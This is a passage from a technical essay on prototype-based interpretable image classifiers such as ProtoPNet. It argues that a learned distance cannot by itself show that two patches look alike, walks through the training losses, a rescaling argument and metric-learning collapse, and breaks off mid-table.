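# When a model learns the distance used to judge its own interpretability

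## Prototypes, learned distances and why the test may be circular

A prototype-based neural network classifies each input by comparing it with stored examples, called prototypes. Given a photograph of a bird, such a network names the species and lists which patches of the photograph look like which patches of known birds. An ordinary neural network returns only the name, but people who have to act on a classification, in medicine for instance, often want a reason they can check. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on networks that compare parts of an input instead of the whole. The papers were published at leading venues between 2019 and 2025, and 42 of them deal with images.

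In these networks the list of matches is the explanation, so the explanation depends on how the network measures similarity. It usually uses a distance, which is learned in training. If training can make the distance small, a small distance may show only that training worked, not that a person would see any similarity.

### A bird classifier, step by step

Most later work is modelled on ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to tell apart 200 species of birds.

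The model takes a photograph of 224 by 224 coloured pixels. Its **encoder**, a stack of layers that starts from filters already trained on a large general collection of images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to one patch of the photograph and holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list can be read as the coordinates of a point, so the photograph becomes 49 points in a space of at least 128 dimensions, called the **latent space**. The axes of this space have no names such as "beak length", and what they respond to depends on training.

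A **prototype** is one more point in the same space. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, 2,000 in all. For every prototype the network computes the straight-line distance d to each of the 49 patches, keeps the nearest patch, and converts the distance into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. The score is high for a patch near the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total.

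*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains the network's choice of species as a person might, on the grounds that the head and wing bars in the photograph each resemble those typical of the species.

### What it means to learn a distance

Ready-made distances exist for most kinds of data, and the most familiar is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013) point out in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* that a general-purpose distance often misses what matters in the data at hand. **Metric learning** fits the distance to examples instead. Someone supplies pairs labelled similar or dissimilar, and an algorithm adjusts the distance until the similar pairs lie close together and the dissimilar pairs far apart. In a common version, given in *Algorithms for metric learning via contrastive embeddings* (2018),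 the algorithm looks for a mapping f such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ is at most u for every similar pair and at least ℓ for every dissimilar pair, where u and ℓ are thresholds. The algorithm learns only f and keeps the ordinary formula for distance.

ProtoPNet fits this description, with its encoder as f. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions in passing that the network "also learns a similarity metric". Below, **learned distance** means a distance whose values depend on parameters set by training.

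Bellet and colleagues note that metric-learning methods usually derive their similar and dissimilar pairs from class labels and treat those pairs as correct from then on. Chen and colleagues likewise trained their network with one species name per photograph, without labels for heads and wings or for which heads look alike. Training adjusted the encoder and the prototypes together, rewarding correct species names and short distances between a photograph and the prototypes of its own species. "Similar" therefore begins by meaning "useful for recognising the same species", and comes to mean "looks alike" only as a by-product, if at all.

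### Two claims about resemblance

"This looks like that" contains two claims. The first is that the prototype looks like real data, so that it stands for something one could find in a photograph. The second is that the new input looks like the prototype. The first can be true without the second, since a prototype may be a good picture of a sparrow's head and still be matched with a patch that doesn't visibly resemble it.

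*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a forerunner of ProtoPNet that classified handwritten digits and other small images. Its prototypes could settle anywhere in latent space, so Li and colleagues had to argue that the prototypes looked like real data. A decoder, which turns latent points back into images, produced a picture of each one. Training pulled every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, and Li and colleagues reasoned that a continuous decoder should turn two very close points into similar-looking pictures. The argument therefore depended largely on a small latent distance, though continuity alone does not determine how small it must be. They also looked at the pictures, and most of the decoded digits resembled handwriting.

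Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder, which had failed to produce realistic pictures from natural images, and used **projection** instead. This training step replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded patch from a training photograph of the same species. The prototype is then the encoding of a real patch, and in that sense it looks like real data by construction. It is less certain that the displayed patch fairly represents what the prototype responds to, because the learned distance determines both which training patch is chosen and how the picture is cropped. The displayed rectangle encloses the pixels where the prototype's own similarity map reaches its top five per cent.

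Chen and colleagues argue in two steps that a new input looks like the prototype. First, a high score means that some patch of the input lies close to the prototype in latent space, which follows from the formula. Second, they say this closeness means that the patch has "a similar concept to what the j-th prototype represents". The second step does not follow from the formula, because it requires that patches the encoder places close together also share something a person would recognise. The reason to expect this is that training has arranged the latent space in the right clusters, but the same learned distance measures how tight those clusters are.

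### Where the circle lies

The evidence that patch a looks like patch b is that the learned distance between them, d(a, b), is small. But d depends on the encoder's parameters, and training adjusts those parameters partly to make such distances small. It could do so by picking out visible features that the patches share, or anything else that happens to go with the species label. The distance would be small in both cases, so a small distance gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. The test is circular because training was free to make the distance small whether or not the patches look alike.

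For a photograph that wasn't used in training, a small distance is a real finding, because the encoder could have placed the new bird elsewhere. But it shows only that the encoder places new birds near others of their species, which the accuracy figures already establish. The individual ProtoPNets correctly identified between 76.1 and 80.2 per cent of cropped test photographs, at most 3.5 percentage points below the same networks without prototypes. As Bellet and colleagues describe, researchers normally judge a learned distance by this kind of accuracy too, plugging it into a predictor and hoping that the predictor improves. That test isn't circular, because the correct answers come from outside the model, but circularity becomes a problem when the distance is used as evidence that two images look alike.

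Statisticians call a related mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines as using the same data first to characterise a variable and then to draw inferences from it. A closer parallel can arise when language models evaluate search systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) says an evaluation becomes self-reinforcing when the evaluator's output has influenced the design or training of the system under test, and proposes bringing in human annotators as a guardrail. ProtoPNet's test is more strictly circular than either, because the measure and the model under test share their parameters.

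Some designers already separate the two kinds of evidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes an interpretability metric that no training objective directly supervises. The designers used it to find out whether the model is interpretable beyond what they had optimised for.

A ruler's marks are fixed before anyone measures with it, whereas a learned distance changes during training to bring certain images closer together. A distance fixed in advance avoids the circularity, but it may still measure the wrong thing. Training cannot change the straight-line distance between raw pixel values, for example, but that distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a bird moves a few pixels to the left, many of the pixel values change, although a person sees the same bird. Li and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour methods tend to perform poorly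 on raw pixels, and they used a latent space to get a better measure of dissimilarity.

The matches may still be right even if the test is circular. Birds of one species do look alike, and an encoder that sorts them successfully may well do it by plumage. When Chen and colleagues inspected the patches nearest to some of their prototypes, they found heads of black-footed albatrosses around one and yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers around another. They report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally share a concept. This evidence comes from human inspection as well as the learned distance, although the people inspecting the patches were the method's designers. Physics has long had a similar circularity, since testing a theory of mass takes reliable scales and trust in the scales rests on some theory of mass, yet nobody infers that masses are fictions. The circularity removes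 one reason for believing in the resemblance, so the belief needs support from somewhere else.

### Faithful to the model, intelligible to a person

The learned distance needs much less outside support when it is used to explain what the network computed. The score of 3.954 was part of the sum that produced the answer "clay-colored sparrow". Li and colleagues call such explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". Rudin contrasts them with explanations that a second model produces afterwards, since that model may rely on entirely different features from the first.

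This virtue is called **faithfulness**. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A program trained on human-written explanations can produce highly plausible ones that are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that must be verified for every architecture. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an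 open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

An explanation is **intelligible** if a person can see the likeness it reports and correctly infer from it what drove the decision. This requires more than plausibility, because a convincing explanation can give its reader the wrong idea.

The distances a prototype network reports can be accurate and still mislead viewers about why two patches match. Suppose the training photographs of some species had been heavily compressed, which leaves faint traces in the images. An encoder might place two patches close together because both contain those traces. The reported distance and its role in the decision would both be correct, but a viewer shown two bird heads would naturally conclude that the shape or colour of the head had mattered. Elhadri and colleagues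 observe that even without such an accident, it remains unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or something else.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a description must be simple enough for a person to understand, use vocabulary that means something to that person, and match the model's internal reasoning. From this they derive a condition for ProtoPNet that the network should treat two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They argue that pointing to a similarity communicates a reason only when the network's similarity judgments and the viewer's rest on the same grounds. Otherwise, the viewer would have to make sense of the latent space itself, which nobody can read directly.

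The condition does not quite capture the argument, because it concerns whether the network and the viewer agree, while the argument concerns why. A network could judge similarity by compression traces and a person by plumage, and the viewer would still be misled even if the two agreed on every pair of patches in a collection. The condition also asks for too much, since a user sees only the few matches on display and not every possible pair. It is most useful for showing when a network fails, because a clear disagreement over one displayed match is enough to show that the viewer and the network are not using the same similarity.

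### Four views of what the distance should do

Rudin, Li and Chen, with their colleagues, hold that a learned distance makes explanations faithful because the comparison shown is the one that produced the decision. Hoffmann and colleagues answer that two things can be close in latent space without looking alike to people. This objection leads easily to the charge of circularity, that a learned distance cannot test the resemblance it was trained to report. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the sharpest statement of an older position, that calling two things similar is uninformative until one specifies in what respect. On that view, "does this look like that?" is an incomplete question for both the network and the viewer. Elhadri and colleagues want similarity measures aligned with people, and those who share this view would fit the distance to human judgements from the start.

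## The case for letting the model learn its distance

A classifier that reasons from examples needs some measure of distance, and raw pixel values give a poor one. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a column of 20 white pixels (value 1) on a black background (value 0). If the stroke moves one column to the right, 20 pixels turn black and 20 others turn white, so the squared straight-line distance between the two images is 40. The squared distance from the original to an entirely black image is only 20, so by this measure a blank image is closer to the digit than the same digit shifted by one pixel.

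Li and colleagues therefore compared images in a latent space that adapts during training, and they call this adaptiveness "the driving force behind its high quality performance". They built the comparison into the classifier because they wanted an explanation made of the steps the network actually performs. Explaining a trained network from outside, they argue, can easily produce several convincing explanations that conflict with one another, none of them correct.

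### The 2017 network and its four training terms

One half of their network is an autoencoder, which has an encoder f and a decoder g that reconstructs the image from f's output. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, f turns each image's 784 pixel values into 40 numbers.

The other half classifies the encoded image z. It stores m prototypes p₁ … pₘ, which are points in the same 40-dimensional space, and computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each one. A weight matrix, with one row per class and one column per prototype, combines these distances into a total for each class. A final step converts the totals into probabilities.

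The important weights are negative because they multiply distances, not similarities. One of the 15 digit prototypes looks like a 0 and has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, so being far from that prototype greatly lowers an image's score for that class. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype with a weight of −1, all other weights are zero, and the network picks the class of the nearest prototype.

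Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification error. R is the reconstruction error, the average squared pixel difference between a training image and its redrawn version. The multipliers λ, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each of the other terms counts, and all three were 0.05 for the digits. Li and colleagues added the last two terms to make the prototypes interpretable:

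R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

Here x₁ … xₙ are the training images. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest encoded image, and R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded image to its nearest prototype. R₁ would be small if all 15 prototypes sat on a single encoded image, but R₂ would then be large, because most images would have no prototype nearby. R₂ could be small even if a prototype were far from all the data, but R₁ penalises that.

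R₁ provides the closeness that the earlier continuity argument needs. When a prototype p lies very close to f(x) for some training image x, g(p) should look like g(f(x)). For g(p) to look like the real image x, R must also be small, so that the redrawn image g(f(x)) is close to x.

R compares pixels with pixels, so it ties this argument to something outside the latent space. Two pictures that barely differ at any pixel look alike, though pictures that look alike can also have a large pixel distance, as the shifted 1 shows. On the digits, the reconstruction error averaged 4.22 over 784 pixels, or a typical error per pixel of about 7 per cent of the range from black to white. The step that depends on "very close" is weaker, because an encoder can lower R₁ simply by shrinking all its distances.

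Li and colleagues tested the two terms on computer-rendered cars, classified by which of 11 angles they were seen from. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes didn't look like real images, whether or not R₂ remained. When only R₂ was removed, some prototypes resembled one another and the set no longer covered the data. This is fairly good evidence that realistic prototypes need R₁, and it doesn't depend on the latent distance, because the experimenters judged the pictures by eye. But they looked at only 11 prototypes per version and didn't compare them with new cars, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a new car resembles the prototype it matches.

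The decoded cars all had the same average colour. Li and colleagues infer that the network made little use of colour to tell angles apart. For that task, the learned distance is better than pixel distance, which is large between a red car and a white car at the same angle. But a person asked whether those two cars look alike might mention colour first.

The weights also showed that a prototype's picture can mislead. One digit prototype looked like a 2, yet its most negative weights were for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), ahead of 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues explain that the shape looks like a 7 if you hide its tail and like an 8 if you join its ends. That may be right, though they found the likeness only after seeing the weights. Someone with only the picture would have misjudged what the prototype does, but the mistake was easy to find because the network's weights can be inspected.

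### From whole images to patches

Comparing whole images makes little sense when different parts of an image resemble different things. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a building with elements in two architectural styles. Chen and colleagues therefore made each ProtoPNet prototype the size of a single patch, so that the model can match a bird's head with one training photograph and its wing with another. In their example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of its species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing.

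Training has three stages. In the first, it adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together to minimise

CrsEnt + λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep

CrsEnt is the classification error again. The cluster cost Clst and the separation cost Sep both depend on the shortest distance between a photograph's patches and a set of prototypes:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over the patches z of photograph i and the prototypes pⱼ of its own species

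Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over the patches z of photograph i and the prototypes pⱼ of all other species

Clst is the patch version of R₂, with species labels added. It is small when every training photograph has at least one patch near at least one prototype of its own species. Sep has a minus sign, so training lowers Sep by pushing patches away from the prototypes of other species. The last-layer weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. A patch too close to another species' prototype therefore raises both Sep and the classification error.

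Chen and colleagues introduced Sep so that prototypes would capture what is characteristic of a species. As a side effect, the learned distance departs from how alike things look. If two sparrow species have nearly the same wing pattern, Sep still rewards the encoder for placing the wings of one far from the wing prototypes of the other.

The second stage is the projection described earlier. The third stage adjusts only the last layer, pushing its weights of −0.5 towards zero so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is one species because it does not look like another". The three stages can repeat.

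Projection moves the prototypes after training has already placed them, which could damage accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that a short enough move can't change a confident answer. Suppose each species has m′ prototypes, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far projection may move a prototype, relative to its distance from the nearest patch of the image. Under some further assumptions, the total for the correct species falls by at most

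m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the total for any other species rises by at most the same amount. With ten prototypes per species this bound always exceeds 6.9, so the guarantee covers only images on which the winning species leads by nearly 14 points or more. The theorem shows that projection can be harmless, but whether it was harmless in a given network is a matter for measurement. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, observe that projection may lower accuracy early in training and that the effect settles later. They decide when to stop training by checking accuracy both before and after projection.

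### What projection settles

Projection makes each prototype the encoding of a real patch, so the claim that prototypes look like real data no longer depends on a decoder, a continuity argument or a small R₁. This is an advantage because an arbitrary point in latent space may not correspond to any realistic image. *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes this point about averages of several encoded images.

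Later work has confirmed the doubt about the displayed picture. ProtoPNet places the frame around the patch by enlarging its coarse 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph. According to *This actually looks like that* (2024), the framed area does not match the large region of the photograph that feeds into the cell. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compares this method with two others that trace a score back through the encoder to the pixels, and finds the enlarged map less faithful. In some examples from ProtoTree, a related network, the frame missed the bird and wrongly suggested that the network relied on the background. Better drawing methods can correct this without changing the learned distance.

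Projection doesn't support the claim that a new input looks like the prototype. It ties the prototype to a real patch, but the encoder still determines which new patches land nearby. An encoder can map two very different patches to almost the same point if the difference doesn't help identify the species. In one respect, ProtoPNet supports the claim less well than the 2017 network does. The 2017 network's reconstruction term R forced its encoder to keep enough detail to redraw the image, but ProtoPNet has no decoder, so its encoder may discard any detail that doesn't help reduce its training loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used faint noise and image compression to construct cases in which closeness in latent space doesn't match visible similarity.

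### The same numbers explain and decide

Rudin's argument for interpretable models begins with the usual alternative, which is to use a simpler model to imitate an opaque one. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but an imperfect one is wrong in some cases, and a user can't tell whether the current case is one of them.

Rudin illustrates how an imitation can point to the wrong features with software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data Rudin studied. An imitation that used race could therefore predict the software's output fairly well and wrongly suggest that the software uses race.

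Heat maps have a different weakness because they show which pixels mattered to a network's output but not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

A prototype network can be explained without building an imitation of it. Willard and colleagues describe each part of its reasoning as a visible comparison followed by a product and a sum, all of which a person can audit. This argument for explaining the network directly applies especially to the distance. If a designer kept the learned distance for classifying but chose the displayed matches by a distance that people find more natural, the matches might look better, but they would no longer be the ones that determined the class. To understand what the network did, a person has to see the matches chosen by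 its own distance, including the odd ones.

However, the argument covers the whole sum, while viewers usually see only the few highest scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a toy network with five prototypes for two species of penguin. One image scores 8 on the royal penguin's beak, its highest score, and 1 and 3 on two features of the emperor penguin. The network answers "royal" by 115 points to 47. A second image also has a highest score of 8 on the royal penguin's beak, but it scores 6 and 7 on the two emperor features, and the network answers "emperor" by 137 points to 115. An explanation showing only the top match would be the same for both images, although the answers differ.

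Soria and colleagues then trained real networks and counted how many of the highest scores are needed to be certain of the network's answer. They assumed that each remaining score could be anything from zero to the lowest known score. The average was 239 scores for birds, in a network that started with 2,000 prototypes, and about 25 for car models. These counts may be too high, since some of the combinations they allow may never arise from a real photograph. Even so, both are far above the roughly seven items that Rudin cites as the limit of human attention. The full explanation is faithful but too long to read, and shortening it leaves out scores that can change the answer.

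A list of prototypes can also misrepresent what the network has learned. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) found that 61 per cent of the prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on handwritten digits were not the nearest prototype to any training image. Such a prototype can still add to the totals, but it may not represent any group of images.

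The audit also covers only the steps from the distance onward, because the encoder before it is an ordinary neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* says that people may be unable to understand the full mapping from image to latent space but may still be able to check by eye what the network has extracted. An ornithologist can see that one patch shows a wing and the other a foot without understanding the encoder. This is probably the best answer to the charge of circularity, since the learned distance is then used only to suggest a match, which a person can reject, although the evidence that the patches are alike then comes from that person.

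### What it costs in accuracy

Faithful explanations would be harder to defend if providing them made the classifier much worse. Rudin considers a rule that would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would have an effect only if such interpretable models exist.

The prototype network of Li and colleagues classified handwritten digits with 99.22 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 99.24 per cent when an ordinary layer replaced the prototypes, and 99.23 per cent for a plain network without a decoder. On car images, accuracy was 93.5 per cent with prototypes and 94.2 per cent without, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

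Birds are harder. The loss of 3.5 percentage points mentioned earlier was the worst result among the six encoders Chen and colleagues tried, and two of the six gained accuracy with prototypes, by 1.5 and 2.9 points. Adding together the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to the best systems of the time, but a reader of the explanation then has three sets of prototypes to examine.

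Gautam and colleagues later compared a whole-image version of ProtoPNet with a plain network on seven image collections. The ProtoPNet version did better on two, equally well on two and worse on three, with the largest loss, 3.7 points, on a collection of everyday objects and animals. They also tried a simpler design that keeps an already trained encoder unchanged, clusters the encoded images of each class and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network on all seven. Evidently, prototypes barely reduce accuracy when the encoder already separates the classes well, even if it was trained without them. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of the field in medical imaging, still describes ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary networks.

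Careful tuning can remove the remaining gap. Willard and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance with one based on the angle between latent points and searched systematically for good training settings. Their best network, chosen without using the test photographs, identified the bird in 86.4 per cent of uncropped images, against 78.7 per cent for a baseline with the same type of encoder. The prototypes may account for little of the improvement, since Willard and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in these networks to the angular measure and to tuning.

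Rudin offers a general reason to expect that requiring interpretability will reduce accuracy only slightly. A finite dataset usually permits many models that are about equally accurate but compute different things. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, and if it is large, it probably contains an interpretable model. This is a reason to look for one, but it does not guarantee that the search will succeed in any particular case.

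If many models classify equally well, we cannot tell from the accuracy of a model with a learned distance whether its prototypes make sense to a person. Willard and colleagues scored prototypes from 0 to 100 by averaging three measures: how few prototypes a model uses, how steady their scores remain when noise is added to the image, and how reliably each one responds to the same part of the bird. Their best network scored 67.6 when they chose its settings for accuracy alone. When they chose the settings for both accuracy and prototype quality, the score rose to 81.4 and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, to 86.2 per cent.

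## How a trained distance can shrink while resemblance stays the same

A low R₁ means that each prototype lies close to some encoded training image, and Li and colleagues expected such prototypes to decode into realistic pictures. But training also sets the scale of the latent space, so an encoder can cut R₁ to a hundredth of its value without changing any prediction or picture. Training on class labels also places images of the same class close together even when they look different.

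### Shrinking every distance by the same factor

Take a trained network of the 2017 kind, with encoder f, decoder g, prototypes p₁ … pₘ and weight matrix W. Choose a number c between 0 and 1 and build a second network with four changes:

- The encoder multiplies its output by c, so f′(x) = c f(x).
- Each prototype moves to p′ⱼ = c pⱼ.
- The decoder divides its input by c before doing anything else, so g′(z) = g(z/c).
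- The weight matrix becomes W′ = W/c².

Every latent distance shrinks by the factor c, and every squared distance by c²:

‖f′(x) − p′ⱼ‖² = c² ‖f(x) − pⱼ‖²

The new weights are larger by a factor of 1/c², which cancels the shrinkage. Each class gets the same total as before, so the classification error E does not change. The reconstruction error R does not change either, because g′(f′(x)) = g(c f(x)/c) = g(f(x)). The decoder undoes the scaling for prototypes too, so g′(p′ⱼ) = g(pⱼ) and each prototype decodes to the same image as before. Only R₁ and R₂ change, becoming c²R₁ and c²R₂, because both are averages of squared latent distances.

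With c = 0.1, all squared distances fall to a hundredth of their original values. Suppose an image lies at a squared distance of 0.4 from the prototype that looks like a 0, whose weight for the class 0 is −25.66. The prototype contributes 0.4 × (−25.66), or about −10.26, to that class's total. In the rescaled network it contributes the same amount, 0.004 × (−2,566). If R₁ and R₂ were 0.4 and 0.6, they become 0.004 and 0.006. With both multipliers at 0.05, their combined contribution to the loss drops from 0.05 to 0.0005. A person could not tell the two networks' sets of 15 decoded prototypes apart.

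The loss of the rescaled network is

E + λR + c²(λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂)

which falls whenever c falls. So as long as R₁ or R₂ is above zero and nothing else fixes the scale, some other network has a lower loss with exactly the same predictions and pictures.

### What the continuity argument needs

A continuous decoder turns two latent points into similar pictures if they are close enough, but how close they must be depends on how steep the decoder is. Mathematicians measure steepness with the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

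‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ K ‖a − b‖

holds for all pairs of latent points a and b. The left side is the pixel distance between the two pictures. Now let a be a prototype p and let b be f(x), the nearest encoded training image. Adding the reconstruction error of x gives a limit on how far the prototype's picture can be from a real image:

‖g(p) − x‖ ≤ K ‖p − f(x)‖ + ‖g(f(x)) − x‖

Rescaling multiplies the latent distance by c. It also multiplies K by 1/c, because a step in the smaller space changes the picture as much as a step 1/c times longer did before. Their product, which limits how much the two pictures can differ, stays the same. If K is 20 and the latent distance is 0.5, the pictures differ by at most 10. With c = 0.1, K is 200, the distance is 0.05 and the limit is still 10.

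For handwritten digits, a limit of 10 guarantees almost no resemblance. The handwritten 1 described earlier, a column of 20 white pixels, is only √20, or about 4.5, from a blank image. The typical reconstruction error on the digits was about 2.1, the square root of 4.22. To guarantee that a prototype's picture is closer to a real digit than that 1 is to a blank image, the product of steepness and latent distance must be below about 2.4. R₁ supplies only the latent distance, and none of the four loss terms limits the steepness, K. Anyone with the decoded picture can skip the inequality and compare the picture with training images directly, as Li and colleagues did by eye.

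ProtoPNet has no decoder, so no such inequality links its latent distances to visible differences. The steepness of its encoder guarantees only that patches with nearly identical pixels land close together in latent space. The claim "this looks like that" requires the converse, that patches which land close together look alike. For example, an encoder that sends every patch to the same point has zero steepness, but it scores every pair as a perfect match, even when the patches look different.

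### What keeps the scale in place

A real network may not be able to rescale itself exactly. The encoder for the digits ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes each of the 40 outputs into the range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues chose it so they could start the prototypes at random positions within that range. The sigmoid limits how large distances can grow but not how small they can become. Because its graph is curved, it can't multiply an arbitrary set of outputs by exactly 0.1. Near its midpoint, however, the graph is almost straight. Inputs between −0.4 and 0.4 give outputs between 0.401 and 0.599, where a straight line would give 0.4 and 0.6. An encoder with small weights in its last layer can therefore keep all its outputs close to 0.5, where it can rescale them almost exactly.

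The rest of the network can also determine the scale of the distances. In the simplest 2017 version, all important weights stay at −1 and can't grow to make up for smaller distances, so shrinking the space makes correct answers less confident. This raises E. A penalty on large weights would also discourage shrinking.

ProtoPNet's score formula compares distances with a fixed constant, 1, so shrinking every distance raises the scores. The clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If all distances shrank to a tenth and ε stayed negligible, those scores would rise to about 8.54 and 5.79. The gap between them would grow only from 2.51 to 2.75, so the network's preference would barely change. But anyone who read the scores as amounts of likeness would conclude that the bird had become far more similar to both heads.

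In the experiment with rendered cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images when R₁ was removed. R₁ therefore does more than shrink the space, because removing it would not have changed the decoded prototypes if shrinking were its only effect. Moving 11 prototypes towards the data is probably easier for training than shrinking the whole space and steepening the decoder to match. But the experiment only compared training with and without R₁, so it did not show how much of R₁'s final value came from moving the prototypes and how much from shrinking the space. R₁ can therefore be useful in training even though its reported value is weak evidence. If one network has an R₁ of 0.4 and another has 0.004, the difference may come only from the second network using a smaller scale.

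Dividing R₁ by the average squared distance between encoded images would cancel the common factor c². The ratio would measure how close the prototypes lie to the data relative to the data's spread. Training could still change the ratio by stretching some directions of the latent space and compressing others.

### How metric learning avoids the trivial solution

If a distance is trained only to bring similar pairs together, the best solution is to make every distance zero. *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information* (Xing, Jordan and colleagues, 2002) presents a method that avoids this. It lets users show by example what they consider similar, since one dataset can often be clustered in many plausible ways. The method minimises the squared distances between similar pairs, but requires the distances between dissimilar pairs to add up to at least 1. This rules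 out a distance of zero everywhere, as well as a valid distance that has been shrunk too far.

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, used a margin m instead. A similar pair at distance D adds D²/2 to their contrastive loss. A dissimilar pair adds (m − D)²/2 if D is below m, and nothing otherwise. Hadsell and colleagues call the term for dissimilar pairs crucial, because minimising only the distances within similar pairs "will usually lead to a collapsed solution".

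Suppose m is 1, a similar pair is 0.2 apart and a dissimilar pair is 1.2 apart. The total loss is 0.02, all from the similar pair. If every distance shrinks to a tenth, the similar pair's loss falls to 0.0002, but the dissimilar pair is now 0.12 apart and adds about 0.387. The total is now about 19 times larger, whereas in the 2017 prototype network the same shrinking lowers the loss.

A triplet loss trains a model to place an example closer to a similar example than to a dissimilar one. If all points coincide, both distances are zero, so the similar example is not closer. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) observes that researchers often treat the distances inside a classifier as side effects of classification instead of training them explicitly.

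Prototype networks train distances, but the loss terms R₁ and R₂ only pull points together. The classification and reconstruction terms require different images to stay distinguishable, which larger weights and a steeper decoder can ensure at any scale. ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes species apart and so reduces the benefit of shrinking, but it has no margin and therefore doesn't set a definite scale.

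Pushing dissimilar pairs apart does not prevent every kind of collapse. Facebook AI's *Understanding Dimensional Collapse* describes an experiment with SimCLR, a method that treats two altered copies of one picture as a similar pair and different pictures as dissimilar. The encoded images still stopped varying along about 30 dimensions. A visible difference that the encoder might have recorded in those dimensions then adds nothing to the distance.

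A margin also doesn't affect which pairs count as similar. In bird classification, that depends on the species label. A male red-winged blackbird is black with a red shoulder patch and the female is streaked brown, yet a loss based on species labels pulls their representations together.

### Why labels bring unlike images together

Ordinary classifiers show this pull in an extreme form. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 models, using three types of network and seven collections of images. They kept training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In this late phase, the networks' representations of the images in each class moved closer to their class average, until the variation within classes was negligible compared with the variation between them. This is **within-class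 collapse**, part of a wider pattern they named neural collapse.

The usual classification loss favours treating all images of a class alike. With two classes, an image whose correct class outscores the other by t has a loss of log(1 + e^(−t)). Two images of the same class with leads of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 0.181, while two with leads of 2 have an average loss of 0.127. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), describes the general result that replacing all the outputs for a class with their average never increases the loss. This result concerns the network's final outputs, and different latent points can produce the same output. It therefore explains why training draws the latent points of a class together, but does not prove that they must meet.

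An invented example shows how collapse affects a nearest match. Four photographs are labelled only "animal" or "object": a bird in the sky, a horse in a field, an aeroplane in the sky and a truck in a field. An encoder gives each photograph two coordinates, one for the scenery and one for whether it shows an animal or an object. The bird is at (0, 0), the horse at (4, 0), the aeroplane at (0, 1) and the truck at (4, 1). Training then moves each photograph 95 per cent of the way to the average of its class. The bird moves to (1.9, 0), the horse to (2.1, 0), the aeroplane to (1.9, 1) and the truck to (2.1, 1). The table gives distances from the bird and the corresponding ProtoPNet scores, ignoring ε.

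| Compared with the bird | Label | Distance before | Distance after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
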